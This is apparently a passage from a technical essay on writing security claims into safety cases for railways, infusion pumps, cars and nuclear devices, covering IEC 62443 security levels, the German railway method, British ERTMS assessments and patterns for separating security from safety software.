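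Multiplying the numbers is also meaningless, because the numbers from 1 to 5 give the order of the categories but not the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Braband suggests relabelling the categories A to E and asking what B × C would mean.

The formula still fails even when the categories have real values. If each step on either scale represents a tenfold increase, a remote attack with critical impact carries the same risk as a possible attack with moderate impact, because 1 × 10,000 equals 100 × 100. But the formula scores the first at 1 × 5 = 5 and the second at 3 × 3 = 9, so they get levels 1 and 2. Scenarios with the same score can also differ in risk. In a typical example from Braband, with values like those in published standards, they differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

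The formula also conflicts with the rest of IEC 62443 in two ways. First, it produces one level, but a zone needs seven, one for each group of requirements. Using the same level for all seven could force a railway to encrypt signalling data that doesn't need to be secret, and encryption complicates testing and maintenance. Second, the formula treats a level as an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the series uses it to describe the attacker a zone must withstand. No one had explained how the two were related.

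The draft presented the matrix and the formula only as examples, but Braband thought users would treat them as a blueprint. He called the result dangerous because it let people replace thinking about security with "pseudo-quantification". The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again.

### What the published version requires

The published version (IEC, 2020) requires an organisation to divide its system into zones and conduits, assess the risk and set a target security level for each, and document the resulting requirements. Organisations typically use their own risk matrix, so they also have to justify the level of risk they consider tolerable.

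The published standard still uses likelihood. In the American edition, from ISA (2020), the analyst compares the unmitigated risk with the tolerable risk, looks at existing countermeasures, re-evaluates likelihood and impact, and then checks what risk remains. A company whose matrix multiplies ranks can therefore follow the published standard and still repeat most of the draft's mistakes. According to InstMC's *Cyber security in industry*, the process industries' safety standard, IEC 61511, similarly requires a security risk assessment covering both likelihood and consequences for the systems that shut a plant down in an emergency.

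The end of the procedure is more useful for a safety case. There, IEC 62443-3-2 has separate clauses for documenting assumptions about the operating environment and for describing the threat environment. A hospital would list among its assumptions that only staff can reach the pump network, and a safety reviewer could then check this. The 2020 edition is still in use, and Singapore Standards' *SS IEC 62443-3-2* (2026) adopts it unchanged.

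### The German railway method

German standards bodies took a different approach in a preliminary standard, DIN VDE V 0831-104. DIN (2015) presents it as filling a gap, because signalling standards had until then treated IT security almost entirely as a matter of communication. The method, which Braband describes, starts from the attacker and avoids estimating likelihood.

The team first decides whether a zone or conduit faces deliberate attack at all. If it doesn't, all seven groups of requirements get level 1. Otherwise the team scores the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and reads off a preliminary level:

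| Attacker's know-how | Low resources (2) | Medium resources (3) | Extended resources (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific (3) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended (4) | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The table gives slightly more weight to resources than to skills. A rich attacker with common skills gets level 4, while a brilliant attacker with few resources gets level 3, because it is easier to hire skilled people with money than to obtain equipment through skill. If the team expects several kinds of attacker, it uses the highest level. Braband stresses that the scores should describe realistic attackers, not what an attack would need to succeed.

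The team then looks for three mitigating factors: whether the attacker has to be on site, whether investigators could trace and identify the attacker, and whether the attack would have little or no effect on safety. Each counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and

final level = preliminary level − the largest of the three.

The level therefore drops by exactly one, whether one factor applies or all of them do. The method doesn't score motivation separately, because Braband considers it closely linked to location and traceability. For example, an attacker who has to climb a fence in front of a camera needs a stronger motive than one attacking from home.

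Finally, the team applies the level to the seven groups. Braband proposes leaving data confidentiality and resource availability at level 1, since they have little effect on safety in signalling, and giving the other five groups the same level because they depend on each other. This reduces 78,125 possible combinations to four.

### A worked example

For example, a computer in a locked building beside a railway line might control points and signals. The team can take two attacker profiles from EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA's *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023), a joint document from European railway groups that harmonise signalling and train control. A hacker has system-specific know-how (3) and low resources (2), which gives a preliminary level of 3. A rival supplier that wants to embarrass a competitor has extended know-how (4) and medium resources (3), which gives a preliminary level of 4.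 The team uses the higher level, 4.

Suppose the computer has no outside connection. An attacker would have to enter the building, so the first factor is 1. Cameras and entry logs would probably identify the intruder, so the second is also 1. A successful attack could cause a collision, so the third is 0. The largest factor is 1, so the final level is 4 − 1 = 3.

| Group of requirements | Level |
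|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 |
| Use control | 3 |
| System integrity | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 3 |
| Timely response to events | 3 |
| Resource availability | 1 |

Engineers write this as (3,3,3,1,3,3,1), and use it to select detailed requirements from the catalogue in IEC 62443-3-3.

Two years later, the supplier might install a remote maintenance link. An attacker would then no longer have to be on site and might be impossible to trace, so both factors would become 0 and the vector would become (4,4,4,1,4,4,1). The assumption that an attacker must enter the building had therefore lowered the required level by one in five groups of requirements. If the safety case records only the final vector, the engineers who install the link may not realise that they have made the vector wrong.

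### How far the German method can be trusted

The subtraction is less objectionable than the draft's multiplication, because ranks can legitimately be moved down one place. It is still a convention, since no experiment has shown that a locked door makes a level 4 attacker equivalent to a level 3 attacker. But allowing only one step down limits how much a team can gain from optimistic answers.

Traceability is the weakest of the three factors. It discourages people who fear arrest, but perhaps not attackers working for a foreign government or a terrorist who expects to die. Braband also found that railway safety cases usually leave out about ten of the 41 requirements for level 1, because these mostly concern availability and traceability. A team could therefore lower its security level on the grounds that it can trace attackers, even though its safety case contains no evidence of this.

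Braband's remedy is to put all 41 requirements into the specification of every safety-related signalling system, so that level 1 would not need its own security certificate. The German document supports this with an annex that, according to the contents list published by VDE (2015), relates each level 1 requirement to functional safety. This would close the traceability gap at level 1, though a team that wants credit for tracing a capable attacker would presumably need stronger evidence.

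Leaving availability at level 1 depends on trains being safe when they stop, which an attacker can exploit.

The 2023 European guideline from EUG, EULYNX, RCA and OCORA keeps the German table and the reduction for location, but drops the reductions for traceability and limited damage. It also starts from individual threats. The impact of each threat gives an initial level, which falls by one if the attacker has to be on site. The attacker profiles only limit how high the level can go. Each group of requirements then takes the highest level among its threats.

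Suppose the ceiling is 3 and two threats affect availability. Cutting the power supply starts at level 3 but requires the attacker to visit the site, so it falls to 2. Flooding the network with messages also starts at 3 and stays there, because an attacker can do it from anywhere. Availability therefore gets level 3, whereas Braband's default would have given it level 1.

The guideline states its own limits. A small railway may decide that no foreign state would bother to attack it, but it has to keep checking that this is still true. The method does not apply to insiders, because many of the measures in IEC 62443 work by controlling access, which insiders already have. The guideline also assumes that political activists might block trains but would not want to injure anyone. That may be true, but passengers on a blocked train sometimes climb out onto the track, where they could be injured.

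The guideline sets the levels without using likelihood, but a railway using it still estimates likelihood afterwards. Following the European railway specification CLC/TS 50701, the railway rates each threat's exposure and the system's vulnerability from 1 to 3, then combines the two into a likelihood from 1 to 5.

### Starting from the hazard

A vector such as (3,3,3,1,3,3,1) specifies how strong the protection should be, but not which message, file or command could cause a collision. Hazard studies look for these. Bloomfield and colleagues set out an eight-step process for systems that already have a safety case. The team describes the system and identifies possible threats, then refines its models until they are detailed enough to analyse. It does a preliminary analysis, uses it to develop specific attack scenarios, and ranks them by risk, concentrating on large consequences and on differences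 from the existing safety analysis. It then tests how sensitive the results are to its assumptions and reports the results.

An early step in such a study should be to re-examine the hazards that the safety team dismissed. NPSA notes that threats can make plausible some hazards that engineers had judged too unlikely to consider, such as two independent sensors giving the same wrong reading at the same time.

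A fault tree works back from a hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. In *Semi-automatic Integrated Safety and Security Analysis for Automotive Systems*, Fockel, Schubert and colleagues generate these trees automatically from a design and then add attacks to them. Their example is a car that drives itself on motorways and compares its GPS position with what its cameras and other sensors detect. The comparison exposes an error in one source, but if both are wrong in similar ways, the car may accept a false position. The tree represents this with an AND gate, because both events have to happen. A security analyst should ask whether one person could cause both events, rather than multiply the two probabilities.

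The method requires people to mark the threats on the design first. It can then trace how the effects of tampering with GPS data would spread through the car, but it cannot suggest a threat that nobody marked.

### The British train-control assessments

*The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective*, by Bendele, Bishop and colleagues, is the most detailed published account of a scenario-based assessment. It describes three studies for the British government and rail industry. The European Railway Traffic Management System (ERTMS) replaces national signalling systems with a common one. Its train-control part, ETCS, supervises the train from an on-board computer that receives permission to proceed, usually by radio.

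The first examined the specifications. The analysts worked out which components trust each other and what would happen if that trust were misplaced. They developed seven attack scenarios and graded each by factors such as what access and skill it required, how large its effect would be and how hard it would be to prevent. They did not combine the grades into a score, because they considered the weighting a decision for government and industry. They also did not estimate how likely the attacks were to succeed.

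They found that remote attacks generally need less sophistication and can affect more targets than attacks that need local access, but are easier to mitigate. This complicates the German rule, which lowers the security level if the attacker has to be on site. Such an attack may be less tempting, but the railway also has fewer good ways to stop it.

The second study covered a national railway using ERTMS. The analysts drew fault trees for two events, a train moving when it is unsafe and a train not moving when it could. They estimated the capability each attack would need on a scale from A to E. Level A is an unskilled person using other people's tools. Level B is someone with physical access, such as an engineer who can plug in a maintenance console. Level C is someone with a basic understanding of security, and level D is an expert with equipment for trials. Level E is an attacker, usually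 a government, that can build new tools and large test facilities.

A system's SIL turned out to be a poor guide to its weakest point. The signalling computers in the safety layer are SIL 4, but the estimate for attacks on their configuration data was as low as level B. Bendele and colleagues thought this might be too pessimistic. Still, it suggests a requirement that somebody independently verify configuration data before it is loaded. An analysis of how often the computers fail would not have produced that requirement.

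For attacks through the communications network that could kill people, the estimate ranged from C to E. It rose to between D and E if the equipment at each end treated the network as untrusted, so requiring this would exclude attackers at level C. But a range from C to E covers almost everyone from a competent amateur to a national intelligence service, so it would be hard to set a precise target from it. The analysts had only a generic design and said the results were very uncertain.

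The worst accident is estimated to kill 100 or more people, in line with past derailments. A physical attack would probably disrupt one area for about a week. A software flaw might disrupt the whole country for several weeks, because engineers would have to check every unit of the same type.

The third study looked at real on-board equipment. The analysts held a security-informed Hazop with each supplier, working from a simplified diagram of the equipment. The group recorded the possible causes and consequences of each malfunction, any features that would detect or limit the problem, and what to investigate next. Security testers from the company MWR InfoSecurity then tried the possible attacks at the suppliers' test sites. They sent correctly formatted messages that were meaningless in the application, and examined what an intruder could do on a network that the designers had assumed was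 closed. The train owners wrote the resulting recommendations into their contracts with the suppliers as security requirements.

Outsiders cannot judge how well any of this worked, because the findings would reveal weaknesses and are therefore confidential. The method also depends heavily on which experts take part. Two groups could easily produce different lists of attacks, just as two reviewers of the same safety argument found mostly different flaws. The national study left out theft of information, although the analysts recognised that stolen information could enable later attacks. The results rank attacks by capability and impact, so a railway that wants to know its risk still needs an intelligence agency to tell it who has those capabilities and might use them.

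### Rating how hard an attack is

The car industry routinely makes this sort of judgement. Its cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, calls for an attack-feasibility rating for each path an attacker could take. Analysts commonly produce it by scoring the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the vehicle that the attack would need, and how long the opportunity lasts. They convert the total score into a rating from very low to high, then combine that rating with the impact to give a risk value. This is nearly the opposite of the German method, because it rates the attack rather than the attacker.

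Feasibility's advantage over likelihood is that people can test it. A rating that assumes an attack takes six months is wrong if two engineers manage it in a week. But a difficult attack may still be likely if somebody wants the result badly enough. Adding scores also assumes that factors such as time and expertise are interchangeable at a fixed rate.

Opportunity is the hardest factor to score sensibly. *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Telemetry Enabled Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2019) estimates the chance of an attack on a heart implant by adding ranks for the attacker's capacity, opportunity and motivation. One kind of attack is possible only when the patient visits the doctor, on about two days a year. That is a good reason to expect few opportunistic attacks, but someone who wants to harm a particular patient could plan around this limit by finding out the date of the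 next appointment.

A feasibility rating can also change suddenly, even if the vehicle stays the same. NPSA gives the example of a newly released tool that lets less capable people carry out attacks that used to require experts. With the tool, an attack takes less time as well as less expertise.

### From a level to a requirement

Rating attackers and working through scenarios leave different gaps, so it makes sense to do both. Braband accepts the criticism that the German method focuses too much on the attacker, and proposes using scenarios as a check. The team derives a vector from the attacker, then places each scenario in a risk matrix without multiplying any values. If a safety-related scenario falls in an unacceptable cell, the initial level was probably wrong.

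The team can also start from level 1 in every group and work upwards. In Braband's 2016 example, one scenario reveals a problem with authentication and user rights, so the vector becomes (2,2,1,1,1,1,1). Another reveals a problem with integrity, so the team tries (2,2,2,1,1,1,1) and then (2,2,3,1,1,1,1). It reassesses all the scenarios after each change, since a measure that helps with one may affect another. The matrix still has a likelihood column, so some guesswork remains, but the guess now prompts a discussion about one scenario instead of determining the level by itself.

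Some attackers will be more capable than a project can afford to defend against. NPSA suggests designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated capability, and relying on resilience and incident management for those above it. The pump's makers might decide to design for a criminal group with medium resources and system-specific know-how, which is level 3 in the German table. If their hazard study identifies forged dose limits as the worst scenario, they could require the pump to accept new limits only if they carry a valid signature from the hospital pharmacy, with integrity at level 3. In a second scenario, the attacker blocks the pharmacy's server. The pump must then continue to deliver the drug within the last valid limits, a requirement that the German default for availability would not have included.

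## Writing security claims into the safety argument

The infusion pump's makers now have two security requirements that affect safety, one about signed dose limits and one about working without the pharmacy's server. Their colleagues wrote the pump's safety case with accidents in mind. The makers can add security claims to that safety case, reword its existing claims, or write a separate security case and cite it in the safety case.

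### Going through a safety case claim by claim

In 2013 Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed their own outline case for such a pump. For each claim, they asked whether the possibility of an attack would change the claim, the argument under it or the evidence. The next steps in their method are to look for security measures that could support the changed claims, work out how those measures affect the design, and repeat the review.

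| Claim in the original case | Effect of considering attackers |
|---|---|
| The pump on the ward delivers its service acceptably | Describe the assumed attackers as part of the environment, and consider a separate claim about resilience |
| The pump will stay adequate | Widen from accidental events to malicious ones |
| Someone has configured the pump correctly | Same wording, more detail underneath |
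| The nurses have the training to use it | Same wording, more detail underneath |
| The supply chain delivers pumps equivalent to the evaluated one | Same wording, but much more depends on it |
| The evaluated pump has the right safety properties | Widen to include security properties |
| Its makers dealt with hazards and vulnerabilities | Widen from the product to its life cycle and the organisations involved |
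| Its design reduces the risks of everyday use | Add supply, configuration and storage |
| None | New: the pump keeps certain information confidential |
| None | New: the pump does not help anyone attack it or other systems |

Claims that keep their wording can still need a lot of new evidence. Evidence that a trained technician followed the procedure might once have been enough to support the claim about configuration. If the technician could be the attacker, or if someone else could reach the configuration console, the hospital also needs independent checks and access controls. Bloomfield and colleagues matched this claim to ten controls in a catalogue from the American standards agency NIST, including separation of duties and "least privilege", which means giving each user only the access their job requires. The catalogue also helps with compliance, but listing a control does not show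 that it works. For example, a hospital may require individual accounts while the whole ward shares one password.

The supply-chain claim becomes harder to support because someone who replaces the software on pumps in a warehouse has a reason to hide the change, unlike a manufacturer that changes a chip.

The claim about the future has to cover more because attackers may become more capable or more interested, and because a protection may weaken even if nobody touches the pump. Either could shorten how long the hospital can safely keep the pump.

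The claim about vulnerabilities originally covered flaws in the product, but it now also has to cover a programming tool that secretly inserts code and a tester who deliberately withholds a finding. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest marking on the diagram which organisation is responsible for each claim and piece of evidence. This would show an assessor where the argument relies on another company's word.

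Safety cases already deal with integrity and availability, at least implicitly, so confidentiality is the only one of the three classic security aims that is new. A leaked list of the manufacturer's software tools could help someone plan an attack, as could a railway's stolen design documents. The last claim in the table, about attacks on other systems, matters for accidental systems. A pump that treats its patient perfectly may still give an intruder a way to reach the ventilator in the next room.

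Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the safety case would have to address security explicitly, and that this would sometimes require substantial design changes. They were working on a skeleton safety case, and a full one would have many more claims under each of those in the skeleton.

### Sorting the issues and justifying the cost

The tree of claims also helps break up the vague statement that a system is "safe and secure". Bloomfield and colleagues divide it into safety-only issues, security-only issues and issues that concern both. One way to sort issues is to ask which claim in the safety case, if any, a breach would make false. An alarm that is too quiet to hear is a safety-only issue. If someone stole the prices a hospital paid for its pumps, that would be a security-only issue, because every claim about the patient would still be true. Forged dose limits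 concern both safety and security.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes clearer terms and argues that a security issue can defeat a safety argument without being simply a safety issue. For example, the security team is still responsible for the pharmacy's signing key, even though the safety case fails if someone steals it.

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it will be "problematical" to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They do not elaborate, but an example suggests why. Suppose that checking signatures on dose limits costs a hospital £100,000. If engineers expect accidental corruption of the limits to injure one patient every five years, managers can debate whether the check is worth the money. Deliberate forgery has no such rate, so the check might prevent several deaths or none, and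 a year without an attack would not show which.

A company can instead state which attacker it designed for, show that it applied recognised controls, and explain why it rejected the next stronger measure. In its rail code, NPSA also wants organisations to assess how the demonstration that risks are tolerable is affected by their assumptions about attackers' prevalence, capabilities and motives. If a pump is acceptable only because no skilled attacker is interested in it, the regulator should be able to see that.

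The method for including security claims in safety arguments is unfinished. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's Security Informed Safety Working Group released guidance on co-assurance in 2025, but was still developing guidance on evaluating risk where safety and security interact.

### Smart devices in nuclear plants

In a later study, Bloomfield and colleagues considered how security would change the assessment of smart devices for nuclear plants. Smart devices are microprocessor-based instruments, such as radiation monitors and relays, that the user can configure but not reprogram. The researchers analyse what an assessor would need and do not report a trial on a particular device, but their analysis makes several of the 2013 claims more concrete.

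For confidentiality, it gives the example of a device that reveals its identity over the internet. An attacker could find the device with Shodan, a search engine for connected equipment, and then look up its known flaws. The buyer of an off-the-shelf device usually cannot redesign it, so the plant has to restrict access in other ways. The assessment should state this restriction as a condition of using the device.

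For the supply chain, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest evaluating the actual devices that go to the plant, not just a typical example. They concede that this would need cheaper and more repeatable evaluation methods. A plant could also buy devices anonymously or at random, so that suppliers do not know which ones will go to a nuclear plant. A digital signature would help show that nobody has replaced the software in transit.

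The study also calls for an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy. Assessors might split this claim by the organisation that supplied the evidence. British nuclear assessors already audit a supplier's processes and facilities in detail, so they can look for falsified or missing findings. A hospital buying pumps is unlikely to get the same access.

Security protections can also become obsolete before the equipment they protect. A cryptographic hash, for example, is a short fingerprint that reveals whether someone has altered a file. Some hash functions that were once secure can now be broken because attacks have improved, while a nuclear plant may keep its instruments for decades. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the principle that security should not depend on anything that is hard to change, which could greatly affect how safety systems are designed. A pump whose signature check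 is permanently built into a chip would violate this principle.

Another difficulty is that the right security policy may depend on what is happening. The study compares two scales, the level of threat and the severity of the safety problem:

- When both are low, the normal policy applies.
- When the threat is high, the plant may restrict access, and the safety analysis has to show that staff can still work safely.
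- When the safety problem is severe, the plant may relax security, and the security analysis has to show that other protections cover that period.
- When both are high, Bloomfield and colleagues call the situation very uncertain and suggest that staff may need a manual override.

If a hospital lets staff override the pump's login during a medical emergency, the claim that only logged-in staff can change the pump's rate is false during that emergency. The safety case therefore has to specify when the claim applies and what protects the patient the rest of the time.

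Bloomfield and colleagues found that the British assessment framework had the components needed to consider security, but that assessment, regulation and device design would all have to change significantly.

### A flaw in a vehicle update system

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada first tried to build safety and security into one argument from the start. *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates* (2018), by Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues, describes a template for cars that receive software updates by radio. A template is an argument that engineers write before the product exists. At the bottom of each branch, it specifies the evidence they will need and the criteria it must meet.

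When a car is updated over the air, no garage technician checks it afterwards. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an update to an entertainment system that made a head-up display restart repeatedly with bright purple flashes, which would be dangerous for a driver. Over-the-air updates also give attackers a new way to get into the car's systems.

The team derived most of the template from ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and SAE J3061, a guidebook on vehicle security. For the updates, they drew a data flow diagram based on Uptane, an open-source framework for secure vehicle updates, and used Microsoft's threat-modelling tool to generate threats and countermeasures. One of the resulting criteria was that nobody should be able to alter messages in transit between the car and the manufacturer.

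A sample implementation of Uptane did not meet this criterion. In Uptane, a car's primary computer communicates with the manufacturer on behalf of many secondary computers, which control parts such as the engine and door locks. To get the correct time, each secondary computer supplies a random number. The primary computer sends these numbers to a time server, and each secondary computer accepts the server's reply only if it contains its own number. The sample implementation sent the request as unsigned plain text, which allowed the following attack:

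1. The attacker intercepts a request, removes all the numbers and sends it on.
2. The primary computer ignores the reply, and sends its next request without any numbers.
3. The attacker inserts some of the numbers removed earlier.
4. The primary computer accepts the new reply and passes it on, but only the secondary computers whose numbers the attacker chose accept the new time.

A carmaker might program each secondary computer to install an update only if it has recently received the correct time. An attacker could then cause some computers to install the update and others to reject it, leaving the car with a mix of software versions that may not work together. This attack fails if the primary computer signs its request.

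This finding is useful because few engineers would expect a request for the time to affect the brakes or the engine. But the flaw was in a sample implementation, and the harm depends on how a carmaker completes it. The criterion also came from a threat-modelling tool, so a security team might have found the same flaw without a safety case. The template added the link between the unsigned request and a claim about the car's safety during maintenance.

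Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) later used formal verification (mathematical proof) to check Uptane's security properties against a set of threat models. A carmaker could cite this work in its safety case as evidence about Uptane, but would still have to check its own code.

### Rereading a finished safety case for malice

The McMaster researchers later doubted whether safety and security should have equal standing in the argument, because they had noticed that a malicious act can bypass the barriers that safety engineers build against accidents. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), Bandur, Lawford and colleagues proposed finishing the safety case first. Engineers would then reread it from the top, look for every assumption, claim and piece of evidence that someone could deliberately make false, and add what is missing.

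They demonstrated this on a fast-food coffee cup, which contains no software, to show that the method applies to all malicious acts, not only hacking. The top claim is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. The supporting claims are that the cup's requirements are right, the design meets them, production keeps the cup safe, and staff store cups safely and discard unsafe ones. The case assumes that the coffee may be between 80 and 100 °C. It also assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, so the argument can focus on burns.

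The second assumption fails if someone wants to poison the customers, so rereading the safety case brings back a hazard that it had originally set aside in one line. Bandur and colleagues decided that storage needed the most protection, and followed that branch down to the storage of cups before use. There, the safety case relied on protecting the cups from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, printing instructions on the packages, and checking the storage every week. It covered accidental contamination from the surroundings but included no guards against tampering, which would have been costly and seemed unnecessary for the risk of accidents.

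Bandur and colleagues wrote two versions of the improved argument. In the first, they kept the safety claims unchanged and added security claims. In the second, they reworded the claims to cover both safety and security.

| Original safety claim | Appended version | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture, pressure and toxic substances do not harm the cups | Unchanged, with new claims that access is restricted and monitored and that packages are protected from tampering | Packages are in a restricted, monitored area where these things cannot harm the cups by accident or malice |
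| Packages carry storage instructions | Unchanged | Nobody can remove or alter the instructions without leaving a trace |
| Someone checks the storage weekly and records it | Unchanged | At least two people check weekly for damage and tampering, and nobody can alter the record |
| None | People with access are vetted | People with access are vetted |

Appending is simpler, and an assessor can easily see what the security review added. But Bandur and colleagues think it has serious drawbacks. It puts safety and security in small silos, creates duplicate parts of the argument to maintain, and makes people less likely to notice when safety and security interact.

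The weekly check illustrates another drawback. In the appended version, one person with access can contaminate the cups, carry out the check alone and record that everything was fine. The security claims about access and vetting make this less likely, but the check itself is still designed for honest people. Rewording the claim forced the authors to ask whether the check would work against a dishonest one. (They describe the number of checkers and the weekly interval as placeholders.)

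Rewording also has drawbacks, although Bandur and colleagues say less about them. The first reworded claim needs both humidity readings and access logs as evidence. If someone copies a key to the storeroom, the whole claim is in doubt, even though the room is as dry as before. In a railway safety case, an assessor might then have to re-examine a claim they accepted years ago. Appended claims are probably better for a safety case that a regulator has already approved, and reworded claims for a new product from a single organisation.

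A reworded claim sometimes saves work by relying on one mechanism for both safety and security. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) gives the example of messages between computers. Safety engineers often add a cyclic redundancy check, a short calculated value that reveals accidental corruption. Security engineers add a message authentication code, which reveals changes by anyone who lacks a secret key. The authentication code also reveals accidental corruption, which makes the simpler check redundant. However, if the check is removed, protection against ordinary electrical noise depends on a component that the security team may want to replace.

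The McMaster method depends on the quality of the safety case. If the pump's safety case had not stated that only hospital staff can reach the network, the person rereading it would have had nothing to mark. Bandur and colleagues try to reduce this problem by requiring a further claim wherever an argument has to be complete. For example, the claim that all hazards have been identified might need a further claim that an independent team looked for more and found none. They also emphasise that their method is not a full security analysis. They had not yet compared it with an approach that treats safety and security equally, so there is no evidence about which finds more problems.

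### Citing a separate security case

Organisations that want to change an approved safety case as little as possible can put most of the security argument in a separate security case. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) thought creating one was compatible with typical evaluation processes and expected it to help with training and corporate memory. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has adopted the idea. Its *Guide for Smaller Dutyholders to the Application of the Security Assessment Principles* includes a security case, with claims and arguments, in the structure of a site's security plan.

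Mohamad (2023) reports in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* that the car industry also uses security cases, because ISO/SAE 21434 requires them. A security case argues that a product is "acceptably secure", but companies interpret this differently, so the case must also define its target level of security. A safety case that cites only the conclusion depends on a definition its readers may never have seen. Mohamad also found deficiencies in how safety-critical organisations manage their security evidence, which is another reason not to cite the conclusion alone.

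SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes a notation for splitting an argument between documents. Engineers can use its symbols for modular arguments to show that one module relies on a claim supported by another, but they still have to decide what information should pass between the modules.

At a minimum, the citation should state the claim, the attacker assumed, when the claim expires and who owns it. The pump's safety case might cite the hospital's security case like this:

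| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump accepts new dose limits only with a valid signature from the hospital pharmacy |
| Attacker assumed | A criminal group with medium resources and system-specific know-how, without help from pharmacy staff |
| Expiry | 30 June 2028, or earlier if someone breaks the signature method or connects the pharmacy's server to a new network |
| Owner | The hospital's head of information security |

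A security claim has to use the terms of the safety argument. "The pharmacy server is secure" might mean only that nobody can read prescriptions on it, which would not prevent an overdose. The entry for the claim should also include any conditions that other people have to meet, such as the application conditions Schlehuber describes for railways.

Stating which attackers a security claim covers prevents a safety engineer from relying on more protection than the security team intended to provide. In this example, the claim excludes pharmacy staff, which should prompt someone to ask what happens if a pharmacist signs a dangerous limit, by mistake or on purpose. The safety case has to cover that possibility because the security case does not.

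The expiry entry should list events as well as a date, because a new weakness may appear at any time. In a 2025 guide, BSI pairs assumptions about safety and cybersecurity with measurable, testable indicators. For the pump, one indicator might be the number of network connections to the pharmacy's server.

The owner has to tell the safety team when something changes. NPSA recommends that accountability for such issues be clear and traceable to board level. Clear accountability matters most when a security manager discovers that a claim is false and the hospital would have to withdraw hundreds of pumps.

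Both teams also need to agree in advance on what happens to the safety case if a security claim fails. Nigam and colleagues argue that if a security assessment finds an unacceptable risk of an intruder setting off a car's airbag, the claim that the airbag is safe should become unacceptable too. A score based on the proportion of defeaters ruled out can hide this. In one of their examples, reviewers have identified 60 defeaters and ruled out 25. Adding the attack as another unresolved defeater would lower the proportion only from 42% to 41%, even though the airbag could now go off on a motorway. When a security claim fails, the safety case should therefore treat every claim that depends on it as failed until someone shows otherwise.

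Links between documents do not guarantee that the requirements are consistent. A British government advisory, *Managing tensions between security safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), calls two-way traceability necessary but not sufficient, because the volume of data can overwhelm engineers. It also found no existing examples of how safety, security and human factors analyses might fit together to support the government's "Secure by Design" approach. The four entries are therefore a sensible minimum, but they have no record of success.

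### Secrets, business losses and unknown attackers

A safety case can claim that certain information stays secret, but it is a bad place to keep that information. In *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), Mohamad notes that safety information is usually widely accessible, while threat and risk analyses are sensitive. Even knowing how assessors tested a device can help a capable attacker, according to the nuclear study, so the test methods may also belong in a restricted report.

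Business losses are easier to exclude. Chowdhury and colleagues left financial loss and identity theft out of their template because these do not immediately affect functional safety, and NPSA excludes financial and reputational risks. The 2013 analysis is arguably too broad here, because it includes a claim about protecting information that is valuable in itself, such as a control algorithm, as well as information that could help an attacker. Theft of the pump's dosing algorithm could ruin its manufacturer without harming a patient, in which case it belongs in the security case.

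The same algorithm might also show an attacker how to overdose a patient without setting off an alarm. Engineers should therefore sort information by what someone could do with it, rather than by who would lose money if it leaked. For example, NPSA notes that information about sensitive rail traffic might identify a valuable target. The safety case needs a claim about protecting such information, but it need not cover the manufacturer's lost sales.

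No safety case can list every attacker. Hazard lists may be incomplete too, but attackers, unlike failing motors, deliberately look for weaknesses the analysts missed. For nuclear devices, Bloomfield and colleagues expected government agencies to advise on which threats the design should withstand. Companies in other industries may have to choose those threats themselves and defend their choice to a regulator.

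The safety case can still address attackers beyond the chosen level by considering what happens if an attack succeeds. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to events the designers planned for (the design basis) from resilience to events beyond it, which include threats that the designers dismissed or that nobody thought of. The pump's makers could claim that even if an intruder controls all its networked software, a separate limiter will stop the motor before it delivers a dangerous dose. This claim depends on the intruder being unable to reach the limiter through the same software, but not on who the intruder is or how they got in.

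## Building the separation, and how it fails

The infusion pump's design has to keep the limiter separate from the networked software, even as the security software around the limiter changes every few weeks. Braband and Schäbe describe three patterns that let engineers frequently patch the security software without changing the approved safety program.

### A guard in front of the safety system

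The simplest pattern adds one security component to an existing safety system. On a railway, it might be a filter that lets only permitted messages through to the signalling computer. The safety program stays the same, but the safety team still has to consider that the filter can delay messages or break down, and that connecting it to an outside network may let in the intruders it is meant to stop.

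A filter can also fail without anyone noticing, because if a fault switches off the filtering, the permitted messages still arrive along with everything else. Braband and Schäbe therefore expect a lone filter will very likely need monitoring. A simple check would be to send it a forbidden message now and then and see whether it gets through.

Encryption needs less supervision because it involves two components, one at each end. If either fails, the receiver can't read the messages and soon notices that they are missing. Braband and Schäbe would therefore add no monitoring, as long as traffic is frequent and nothing can disable both ends in the same way. But a technician doing maintenance might turn off encryption at both ends to trace a fault and forget to turn it back on, or leave the factory's default keys in both units. In either case, messages would still arrive normally but without protection.

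*Towards an IT Security Protection Profile for Safety-Related Communication in Railway Automation* (Bock, Braband and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea to a whole railway in the "onion skin" model. The signalling application is in the middle, a security shell surrounds it, and the network is outside. The model assumes that two signalling systems connected by a simple wire would meet the railway standard for safe communication. The shell has to make an open network as trustworthy as that wire. If it does, the safety team never needs to think about the network.

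Bock and colleagues stated three conditions that the shell depends on. At least some parts of the system are in areas that only authorised people can enter. Either direct protection or organisational rules prevent unauthorised changes to the security equipment. Users are trained and trustworthy, though they may make mistakes. They also left four threats to measures outside the shell: insecure installation, operating errors, wrongly assigned access rights and violence. A safety case that relies on the shell needs an owner for each of these. It also needs to address dishonest staff, who are already inside the shell.

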